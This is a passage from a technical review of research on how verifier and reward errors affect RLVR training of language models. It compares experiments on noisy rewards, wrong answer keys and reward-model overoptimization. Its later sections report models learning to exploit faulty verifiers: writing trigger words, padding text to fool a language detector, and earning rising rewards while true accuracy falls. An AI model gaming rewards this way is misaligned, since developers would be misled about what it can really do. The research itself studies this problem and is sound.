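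A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that errors do no harm until the two rates add up to 0.6, and that accuracy then falls by 10 points for every further 0.1, for a total loss of 40 points at J = 0. A quadratic fitted by least squares to the 36 combinations of error rates would put a verifier with both error rates at 20% 7.6 points above a perfect one, although the true difference is zero. The published formula gives a difference of 7.0 points for the same comparison.

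The example does not prove that the real accuracies follow this pattern, but it shows that the fitted curve can predict a gain from noise even when noise does not help. It also suggests that the exchange rates for the 1.5B model may be too low. In the example, 40% of each error lowers accuracy by 20 points, but the fitted curve shows a drop of only 12.7 because it understates the clean accuracy, so a multiplier calculated from it would be too small.

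The 1.5B results suggest that moderate random errors did little harm in a single pass and that accuracy dropped steeply as J approached zero. The value of J at which the harm began and the size of any early gain depend too heavily on the shape of the formula to be reliable.

### False negatives against false positives

Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that accuracy falls faster with false negatives than with false positives, and they base their practical advice on this difference. But the difference is very small in their formula for the 1.5B model. The three quadratic terms together are close to −(FP + FN)², and the two linear terms together are close to 0.57 (FP + FN), so predicted accuracy depends almost entirely on the sum of the error rates, which is 1 − J.

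Three verifiers with a J of 0.6 have similar predicted changes in accuracy: +7.6 points with 40% false positives and no false negatives, +7.0 with 20% of each, and +6.2 with 40% false negatives and no false positives. The largest difference, 1.4 points, is less than half the gain from one doubling of rollouts. This agrees with the theory that the experiment set out to test, in which Rad and colleagues also treat J as the main summary of a verifier's quality.

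In both formulas that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the 0.5B model's runs, false positives are more harmful than false negatives, the opposite of the paper's main claim.

The theory may explain the reversal between the two Qwen models. A smaller model gets more problems wrong, and on such problems false positives slow learning more than false negatives do, as in the coding experiment by Rad and colleagues. The reversal is only weak support for this explanation, because each setting was run with one seed.

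The advice to reduce false negatives first therefore does not apply to every model. It may suit a model that already solves most of its training problems, but for one that mostly fails, reducing false positives might be a better use of the same effort.

### Catching up with a smaller clean run

In an appendix, Mitsuhashi and colleagues extended the range to 4–64 rollouts per prompt. A run with 64 rollouts and 30% error finished above a clean run with 4, so using 16 times as many rollouts more than offset the errors.

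The main formula predicts the same outcome. For the 1.5B model, 30% of both types of error lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points, while four doublings of the rollouts add 13.8. Because the noisy run ended with higher accuracy than the clean run, it needed at most 16 times as many rollouts to match it.

This result contradicts the conclusion, read literally, that compute and verifier quality are not interchangeable, because a noisy run can catch up with a smaller clean run. Mitsuhashi and colleagues are right that catching up takes a great deal of extra compute when J is low, but a developer who already has a weak verifier and plenty of spare compute could still find it worthwhile.

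At J = 0, the verifier's verdicts carry no information, so more compute cannot make up for its errors. A larger group only makes the average of those verdicts more precise. The formula does not account for this. It predicts that a run whose verifier makes each type of error 50% of the time gains 3.4 points with every doubling of rollouts per prompt, so that about 38,000 rollouts would restore the accuracy of a clean run with 8.

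To represent this, a formula would need to make the value of an extra rollout depend on J and reach zero when J does. The published formula adds the effects of errors and rollouts, so it cannot show where rollouts stop being useful. For the same reason, the multiplier of 36 at J = 0.2, which is also an extrapolation, may be too favourable.

The experiment also makes extra rollouts look more useful than they would be with many real verifiers. Mitsuhashi and colleagues flipped each reward independently, so errors partly cancelled within a group, but real verifiers often make the same error on several rollouts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the rollouts in a group come from the same model and prompt, so their answers tend to take the same form. If the checker cannot handle a particular LaTeX expression, it may reject every correct answer in the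 group.

For groups of eight rollouts, Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures, although they caution that some of it may come from the difficulty of the prompts. At that correlation, averaging over eight rollouts reduces the error about as much as averaging over 1.7 independent ones. With 32 rollouts and the same correlation, the equivalent number would rise only to 1.8. Extra rollouts could still help the model find right answers to hard prompts, but they would do little to average out the verifier's mistakes.

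### Why the runs do not show the ceiling

Mitsuhashi and colleagues present their results as a test of the prediction that enough compute closes the gap. They varied the number of rollouts, and had some reason to, because in the January version of the theory Rad and colleagues predict that "more rollouts or training steps" bring a noisy run to the same endpoint more quickly.

Rollouts play a smaller role in that paper's derivation than this phrase suggests. Sampling a finite number of rollouts adds random fluctuations around the average path of learning, and these shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the group size. Going from 8 to 32 rollouts halves the fluctuations but leaves the number of steps unchanged. In the theory, errors are offset mainly by taking more steps, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues did not vary the number of steps.

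The theory predicts a gap after a single pass. When the false positive and false negative rates are both 40%, J is 0.2, and the noisy run learns at one-fifth of the clean run's speed on prompts that the model solves half the time. The slowdown is even greater on easier and harder prompts, so the noisy run would need at least five passes through the data to match the progress a clean run makes in one. A large gap after one pass could therefore reflect either slower learning or a lower ceiling.

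Mitsuhashi and colleagues note that noisy runs take longer to level off, which is consistent with slower learning. If accuracy was still rising when the training problems ran out, the final score depends partly on where the run stopped. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits S-shaped curves with one parameter for final performance and separate parameters for how efficiently a run reaches it. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' formula has no ceiling because it uses the logarithm of the number of rollouts, which grows without limit.

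The KL penalty is a further difficulty because it makes the theoretical final accuracy depend on J. With the penalty set to 0.01, and again without the factor for multiple solutions, the balance equation of Rad and colleagues gives a final accuracy of about 99.7% with clean rewards for a prompt that the original model solves half the time. That accuracy falls to about 97.4% when both error rates are 20%, and to about 93.1% when both are 40%.

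The theory therefore predicts that a gap of several points would remain in these runs even after unlimited training. This gap is much smaller than the measured losses of 18 and 30 points, so the penalty is unlikely to explain most of either loss. But the predicted gap means that these runs could not have confirmed a shared ceiling even if Mitsuhashi and colleagues had continued them.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes other noisy runs that ended below their clean counterparts. Xu and colleagues reached an average score of 51.8 with a rule-based checker and 54.5 after repairing its false negatives. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, random errors mostly delayed learning, but an OLMo model ended lower when the verifier rejected half of the model's correct answers. These results make it less likely that the gap is specific to GSM8K or Qwen. However, these runs were also finite, so the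 results could reflect either a lower limit on performance or learning that had not yet finished.

A direct test would repeat the 40% error runs without the KL penalty, using several seeds, and continue them well past five passes until accuracy stopped rising. Noisy runs that levelled off below the clean ones would be strong evidence against a shared ceiling. The clean runs would have to be equally long, because a model can memorise 7,500 training problems over repeated passes, and its validation accuracy may then stop improving for reasons unrelated to the verifier.

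## The view that moderate error costs little, and the dispute over wrong answer keys

If a verifier with moderate error rates trains a model almost as well as a perfect one at equal compute, a developer has little to offset and no reason to buy extra compute to do it. Researchers have claimed this for both programming and mathematics. The best-replicated evidence comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. But Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that wrong answer keys do serious damage and that a well-known result to the contrary came from a faulty dataset.

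### A coding experiment with small losses

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. To simulate errors, they picked groups of rollouts at random and inverted every test result in them, so the worst programs in those groups received the highest rewards. They redrew the flips each time a problem came up. A flip rate of 20% gives false positive and false negative rates of 20% each, so J is 0.6.

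The paper appeared in April 2026. Its revised version averages two fixed evaluations near the end of training, which avoids selecting each run's highest score, which may be high by chance.

| Flip rate | J | Seeds | Mean validation reward | Difference from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
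| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | too wide to be useful |

Scores fall less than 1 point below the clean runs at flip rates up to 20%, and 2 points below at 30%. Since the untrained model scores 0.487, the runs with 30% flips kept about 95% of the clean runs' gain, and those with 40% flips kept 79%.

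The intervals include larger losses, up to 2.9 points at a flip rate of 20%, and Plesner and colleagues say that their estimates do not establish a tolerance threshold. The intervals also reflect only the variation between seeds on the same 90 problems. One problem is worth 1.1 points, so a difference of "less than 1 point" is less than one problem, and another set of problems could easily shift it. When Plesner and colleagues compare each run's best score instead, the losses at 25% and 30% are 1.7 and 2.1 points, with intervals that just exclude zero, so the loss at 30% is probably real, though small.

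The runs were also long for such a small dataset. At 48 problems per step, the model had gone through the training set about 33 times by the last of these evaluations, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained for a single pass. The extra passes gave delayed runs time to catch up after the clean run levelled off. Plesner and colleagues consider their results consistent with Rad and colleagues' theory.

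Part of the gain came from the −0.25 penalty for responses without a block of code, which the flips did not change. Early in training, many responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so the model could improve a good deal by learning to finish. At a flip rate of 50%, the test results favoured neither right nor wrong programs on average. Learning to finish may be why the best scores at that rate still averaged 0.599, well above the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues could not separate the improvement in finishing from the improvement in programming.

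Even the clean runs used an imperfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that MBPP's original tests accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that a larger set of tests rejects, although only about half of those accepted programs prove wrong on inspection. The validation scores depend on the same kind of tests, so they would not show harm in the form of programs that pass three tests but fail a fourth.

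Some noisy runs scored higher than the clean ones. GLM4 9B, a second model, finished at 0.895 with 10% flips and 0.884 without flips. The revised text does not claim that noise helps, and it describes the idea that reward errors act as a regulariser, mentioned in the previous section, as untested.

A smaller experiment on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also showed no loss. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% flips and 0.603 with 30%. These are the best scores from single runs, and clean training gained only 6 points, so any harm from errors would be hard to detect.

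### The same error rate in other forms

Flipping a whole group turns out to be one of the mildest ways to introduce a given rate of error. Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns, each with a flip rate of 10%:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| all tests, all rollouts in the group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
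| one test, all rollouts in the group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| all tests, one rollout | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| one test, one rollout | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

The best scores fell by 3.0 to 4.6 points when the flips differed between rollouts, and by at most 1.4 points when the whole group shared them. Most of these settings had only one or two seeds, so the sizes are uncertain, but separate flips lowered scores more in both models. A shared flip reverses every advantage in the group, while separate flips scramble the ranking of the rollouts. The headline result, a loss of less than 1 point at a 20% error rate, therefore does not carry over to errors that occur independently in each rollout, which lowered scores by several points at 10%.

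The experiments cannot show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, because of how Plesner and colleagues added the errors. They trained with 25 combinations of the two rates, but for each group they made one random decision about whether to reject all passing results and another about whether to accept all failing ones. If only one of these happens, every rollout in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates does not change the probability of either outcome.

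Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best validation reward was 0.871, against 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, validation reward peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then declined to 0.652. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results they saw, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. The rewards it gave kept rising while true accuracy fell, as one would expect if the model had found an exploitable error. Plesner and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it did, because they measured rewards and accuracy on different problems and ran each judge only once. The larger judge's result fits the phrase "good enough" in the paper's title, but the loss of 20 points with the smaller judge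 is hard to square with it.

Leaky unit tests are one case in which natural errors did little damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The false positives were systematic, but the model evidently did not learn to produce more of them in a way that hurt its performance elsewhere.

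### Earlier claims from mathematics

A year before the coding experiment, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported much greater tolerance of reward errors in mathematics, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, using four rollouts per question. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the rewards of all four rollouts. With 40% of questions reversed, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. The curves cover 150 steps, and accuracy had levelled off by then. With a batch size of 128 and a pool of 57,000 questions, 150 steps cover about a third of the data at most, so the model was unlikely to train on the same reversed question twice.

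Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping each rollout's reward separately would slow learning without affecting the final score much. Plesner and colleagues' comparison of the four patterns suggests the opposite, at least for programming with GRPO.

To explain the result, Lv and colleagues proposed that a response with a wrong answer often contains useful reasoning, and that rewarding such a response does some good. They tested this with a reward that did not depend on the answer. It gave 0.025 for each appearance of one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. The model reached 70.21% on MATH-500. Its accuracy later declined because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it hit the token limit.

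That experiment changes the interpretation of the 40% result. Measured from the starting score of 5%, the run with rewards reversed on 40% of questions kept about 95% of the gain from correct rewards. But the phrase reward produced most of that gain without checking answers. Correct rewards added only 5.6 points beyond the phrase reward, and the run with reversed rewards kept 1.8 of those points, or about a third. This fraction is rough because the scores are peaks from individual runs, but it suggests that the errors did little damage mainly because checking answers added little to the score.

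In the same paper, Lv and colleagues tested natural errors by training reward models of differing accuracy to judge answers to open-ended questions, then using each one to train Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the model trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75%-accurate reward model by a net margin of only 4%. With a 65%-accurate reward model, quality dropped clearly. As in the coding runs, small reductions in verifier quality did little harm, but larger ones did a great deal.

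Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went furthest in *Spurious Rewards*, training on answer keys that were all supposed to be wrong. In the paper's first version, they reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.1 points on MATH-500 from incorrect labels, compared with 29.1 from correct ones and 13.8 from rewarding the answer's format alone. They attributed the gains, like those from random rewards, to the model's existing habits. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a model said to reason better after training should at least beat what the untrained model can do with better prompting.

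### Wrong labels that were right

Shao and colleagues had taken their incorrect labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers to a set of competition problems. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker had marked a correct answer wrong because it did not recognise an equivalent form.

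To clean the data, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. They compared the labels with those lists using a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand. They removed the labels they found to be right, 16.4% of the total, which left 12,769 problems. They found no mistakes by the judge in a final sample of 100. Some right labels may still remain, because if only 16.4% had been right at the start, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more right labels only about 1% of the time. Any that remain would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

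Zhu and Kang then trained the same model with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and three passes through the data. A model trained entirely on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower than one trained on clean labels on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on the AIME competitions and 8.5 lower on the AMC competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and did worse on some benchmarks. The loss in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

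Training on wrong labels also hurt performance when Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem. The resulting model scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Its average training reward was about two and a half times that of the clean run, because the wrong labels had come from the model's own answers, which it could easily reproduce.

More training on the wrong labels widened the gap, according to an appendix that gives the most telling evidence on whether compute helps. The clean run kept improving until about step 600, while the run on wrong labels peaked near step 200, at the end of its first pass, and then declined. Zhu and Kang stopped at three passes because none of the models improved over the next 50 steps. Part of the 8–10 point gap therefore reflects how long they trained, and a developer with a reliable validation set could have lost less by stopping the run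 on wrong labels earlier.

Mislabelled data probably explains only part of the difference between the two papers. On MATH-500, Shao and colleagues' model finished 5.0 points below clean training, and Zhu and Kang's finished 9.0 below. If accuracy falls fairly evenly as the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 100%, going from 84% to 100% should lower accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is less than the 4-point difference between the papers. The rest may come from differences in training and evaluation. Zhu and Kang report results for clean, wrong and random labels and for format-only rewards, but not for the uncleaned labels in the same set-up, which would have isolated the effect of the cleaning.

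The criticism also doesn't affect Lv and colleagues' result, because they reversed rewards directly and used no wrong labels. Zhu and Kang instead object that rule-based verifiers make systematic rather than random errors, which is a fair point about the result's relevance. But Zhu and Kang also say the result shows that models can learn from random rewards with a 3% loss, whereas Lv and colleagues' training collapsed when the rewards became random.

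Other algorithms did not recover the loss. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO, including a correction by Cai and colleagues that assumes errors are random. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO trained on clean data, and none beat GRPO trained on the same wrong labels by more than 2 points on every benchmark.

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to a developer's situation, because people made the errors in the data. It used BIRD, a dataset for Text2SQL, which means turning a question in plain English into a database query. They checked 600 training examples and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. One researcher fixed each example and another checked the fix. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version of the data and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Accuracy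 was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples.

This is strong evidence that fixing labels is worthwhile, and it covers far larger models than the other experiments in the dispute. It is weaker evidence about whether more compute can offset label errors, because ten passes over 600 examples took fewer than 100 steps. Zhu and Kang also ended training when the training reward levelled off. For the uncorrected data, that reward includes the label errors, so it does not indicate whether true accuracy was still rising or had already begun to fall.

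Neither Shao and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues appear to have published a reply. *Spurious Rewards* was last revised in February 2026, a month before the criticism. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR*, a summary by Bridgewater AIA Labs, a sponsor of the work, repeats the findings and links to the cleaned labels, trained models and code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends experiments with random rewards against a different charge of contamination, that Qwen's maths models had already seen the problems. It argues that such leaks affect test sets like MATH-500 but not the training problems used in its own experiments. It does not address the problem of supposedly wrong labels that are actually right.

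### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from quoting error rates that measure different things. Flipping 50% of rewards brings J to zero. Replacing 50% of the labels with wrong ones leaves half the problems with a correct key, so J is about 0.5, less whatever the model gains by matching the wrong keys. Putting the main results on the same scale brings them closer together:

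| Study | Error | Approximate J | Loss against clean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of groups reversed | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% wrong labels | up to 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 25% of groups reversed | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Zhu and Kang, five alternative algorithms | 50% wrong labels | up to 0.5 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions reversed | 0.2 | 3.8 |
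| Plesner and colleagues | 40% of groups reversed | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| Zhu and Kang | 100% wrong labels | 0 or below | 9.8 |

At low error rates, the two sides report almost the same loss. The 1.5-point loss from 10% wrong labels lies well within Plesner and colleagues' interval for 10% flips, although one paper calls an imperfect verifier good enough and the other calls noisy data destructive. The results diverge as errors become more common. At a J of about 0.5, wrong labels cause at least twice the loss that reversed groups do, although the models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. A likely reason is that a reversed group is usually graded correctly on the next pass, whereas a wrong key stays wrong on every pass.

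How much verifier error hurts depends on the task, because a model can only lose what the verifier was teaching it. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, a list of phrases supplied most of the improvement, and in Plesner and colleagues', some of it came from learning to finish an answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found that the effect of random rewards on an OLMo-2 model depended on whether the meaningless text it trained on came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Tolerance for error measured on tasks that mostly draw on a model's existing skills is a poor guide to tasks where it has to learn new ones.

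Models also respond differently to the same errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct labels with the most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, but got worse on graph problems once half were wrong. Llama got worse in maths and science once half were wrong. The Qwen results look more favourable than Zhu and Kang's, but these wrong labels also came from the model's own answers, so some could likewise have been correct. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that results depended on the combination of model and task, with uninformative rewards helping Llama on only two kinds of problem.

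In the weak-supervision experiments, the combinations of model and task that levelled off fastest under clean rewards were the least tolerant of wrong labels, so levelling off quickly may be a warning sign. In maths, Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that the model was memorising the answers it was given. A developer watching only that curve could not have told that the labels were wrong.

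## The view that more training makes exploitable errors worse

Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that J stays positive throughout training. Egashira and colleagues argue that exploitable errors undermine this assumption, because the verifier becomes less accurate as the model learns to trigger them. Extra compute can then make the model worse, which is a risk for developers who respond to a disappointing run by extending it.

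### How training lowers J

A verifier might accept every right answer and any wrong answer that contains a certain word. It would have no false negatives, so its J would be 1 minus the share of wrong answers that contain the word. The table shows a group of eight rollouts, two right and six wrong, as the word appears in more of the wrong ones.

| Wrong answers with the word | Mean reward | True accuracy | J | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
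|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.375 | 25% | 0.83 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.625 | 25% | 0.50 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 | – |

Wrong answers that contain the word get the same advantage as right ones, so the training reward can rise to its maximum while accuracy stays at 25%. Once the reward reaches its maximum, the model learns nothing more from this verifier.

This explains why training might stall, but not why accuracy would fall. A verifier with no false negatives can never have a negative J, so in the equation of Rad and colleagues accuracy could at worst stand still. That equation treats all wrong answers as one option. Here the wrong answers with the word compete with right answers for the same reward, and they can win. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rule for two equally rewarded answers to one prompt under idealised training.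 The log of the ratio between their probabilities changes at a rate proportional to

(difference between their probabilities) × (1 − share of answers accepted)

When a verifier rewards both the right answer and a wrong one, training widens the gap in probability between them, favoring the one the model already produces more often. If the wrong answer is much more common, the right one can become less likely even though the verifier accepts it every time.

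Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for this, again for a verifier without false negatives. Let a be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. True accuracy is a(1 − h), and it falls when

a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a)

If the share of answers accepted rises from 60% to 90% while h, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 50% to 70%, true accuracy drops from 30% to 27%. A high h can also push h higher, because accepted wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to h. In a simple simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved when h started at 10%, rose and then fell when h started at 30%, and fell throughout when h started at 50%.

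Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The set-up made this outcome likely, because they had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples already exploited the error.

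### The arithmetic experiment

Egashira and colleagues compared many kinds of reward error on a single task, adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so they could corrupt the training reward by a chosen rule and still measure true accuracy at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 problems with four rollouts each, and no problem appeared twice. They tested the models on 500 new problems.

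| Verifier during training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
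| accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Egashira and colleagues assigned the labels in the last column from the shape of the training curves. "Delay" understates the harm to the OLMo run with random rejections, which finished 13.5 points below the clean run.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the verifier rejected right answers that used the LaTeX marker, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words until the language-detection software misclassified them. Because only right answers could earn a reward under this rule, both models still learned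 to do the sums, though more slowly. But a model cannot work around a verifier that rejects every answer in some subject. It gets no useful signal there, so training on that subject stalls.

False positives let the models earn rewards without being right. When the verifier accepted near-misses, the false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned a reward, so the last 90% of training steps added little. Accuracy did not collapse, because learning to get close to an answer does not conflict with learning to get it exactly right.

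The two words led to different outcomes because the models associated them with different ways of answering. When the word was "Certainly", the models began with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, but when it was "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up a result. In one example, the model gave −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

The plateau also left more of the model's ability intact. After training with "Certainly", Qwen solved 90.0% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, close to the 91.0% after clean training. After training with "python", it solved 4.0%, compared with 86.2% before any training.

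### Conditional advantage and how common the trigger is

To explain why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They sample responses from the model, compute each response's advantage using an error-free verifier, and average over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (sum of true advantages of responses containing t) / (number of responses containing t)

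In a group of eight responses with four right answers, each right answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. If a phrase appears in three right answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. If it appears in one right answer and three wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.5. A positive value means responses with the phrase are better than average, so rewarding the phrase also rewards some good responses.

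They tested the idea with three-token phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's responses. They trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing one chosen phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
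| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Even rare ones spread, because the model learned them along with correct working. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common, but tended to disappear if they were rare. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, but the run with one finished near the level of clean training, while the run with the other ended with the model repeating its instructions instead of answering.

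Egashira and colleagues suggest that rare phrases of this kind fade because true success does not reinforce them. This can't be the full explanation, since the verifier rewarded "let me verify" every time it appeared. Under the rule given by Li and colleagues, how common the phrase is at the start may also matter. Right answers earn the same reward, and if they are much more common than the phrase at the start, their share grows until few responses contain it. A phrase that starts out more common is more likely to become dominant.

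Neither number can be calculated from the training reward. Measuring conditional advantage requires a reliable verifier, but only for a sample of responses taken before training. Egashira and colleagues used 10,240 responses.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

These runs are hard to reconcile with the idea that J, measured before training, predicts the result. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's responses, and about 84% of its answers were wrong. At most about 15% of the wrong answers could have contained the phrase, so J was at least 0.85 when training began, but the model ended with almost no right answers. With a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, J was only 0.5, but OLMo reached 87.4%.

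A second test changed the near-miss verifier to accept wrong answers only above the true value, or only below it, rather than on both sides. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers, so the error rate at the start was lower and J was higher. The results were still worse, especially for OLMo, probably because a one-sided rule consistently rewards errors in one direction, while errors on both sides partly cancel.

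The damage also depends on how reliably the exploit earns a reward. When "python" earned a wrong answer a reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began recovering after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and both followed nearly the same curve as in clean training. J helps explain the difference. If every wrong answer contains a word that always works, J is 0 and right answers earn no more than wrong ones. With a word that works 80% of the time, J cannot fall below 0.2, so right answers still earn more on average.

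Errors can also interact. When the rule against English was added to the "Certainly" verifier, Qwen answered in Chinese and so rarely wrote "Certainly", which reduced the harm to a delay. In OLMo, the same combination turned a plateau into a complete collapse.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that longer training cannot reliably overcome such errors. They also tried using an error-free verifier in place of the faulty one every few steps. One error-free step in ten was enough to recover most of the performance lost to a plateau, though with a delay. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the error-free verifier on every second step to prevent it. The models usually still triggered the error, but learned to do so while answering correctly.

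### The earlier result on learned reward models

Researchers had measured a similar reversal before verifiable rewards became popular. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a language model against those. They treated the large model's score as the true reward.

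As training continued, the true reward rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. With the true reward set to zero at the start, their fitted formula for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors bend the curve down. The slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero, and the true reward peaks, at

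d = exp(α/β − 1)

The true reward peaks at β exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had almost the same α but a steadily lower β, which made the peak higher and moved it to a larger KL divergence. Small changes in β have large effects. With made-up values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at 0.90, at a KL divergence of about 20. Lowering β to 0.15 raises the peak to 1.55 and moves it to a KL divergence of about 106.

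The formula also implies how much of the gain is lost by training past the peak. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Doubling d from its value at the peak shows that a run twice as long as the best one keeps only 61% of the gain, and a run 2.7 times as long keeps none. These proportions do not depend on α or β, but the formula is approximate and does not hold close to the starting point.

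Best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, produced the same reversal without any training. The true reward followed d(α − βd), with α and β specific to this method. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

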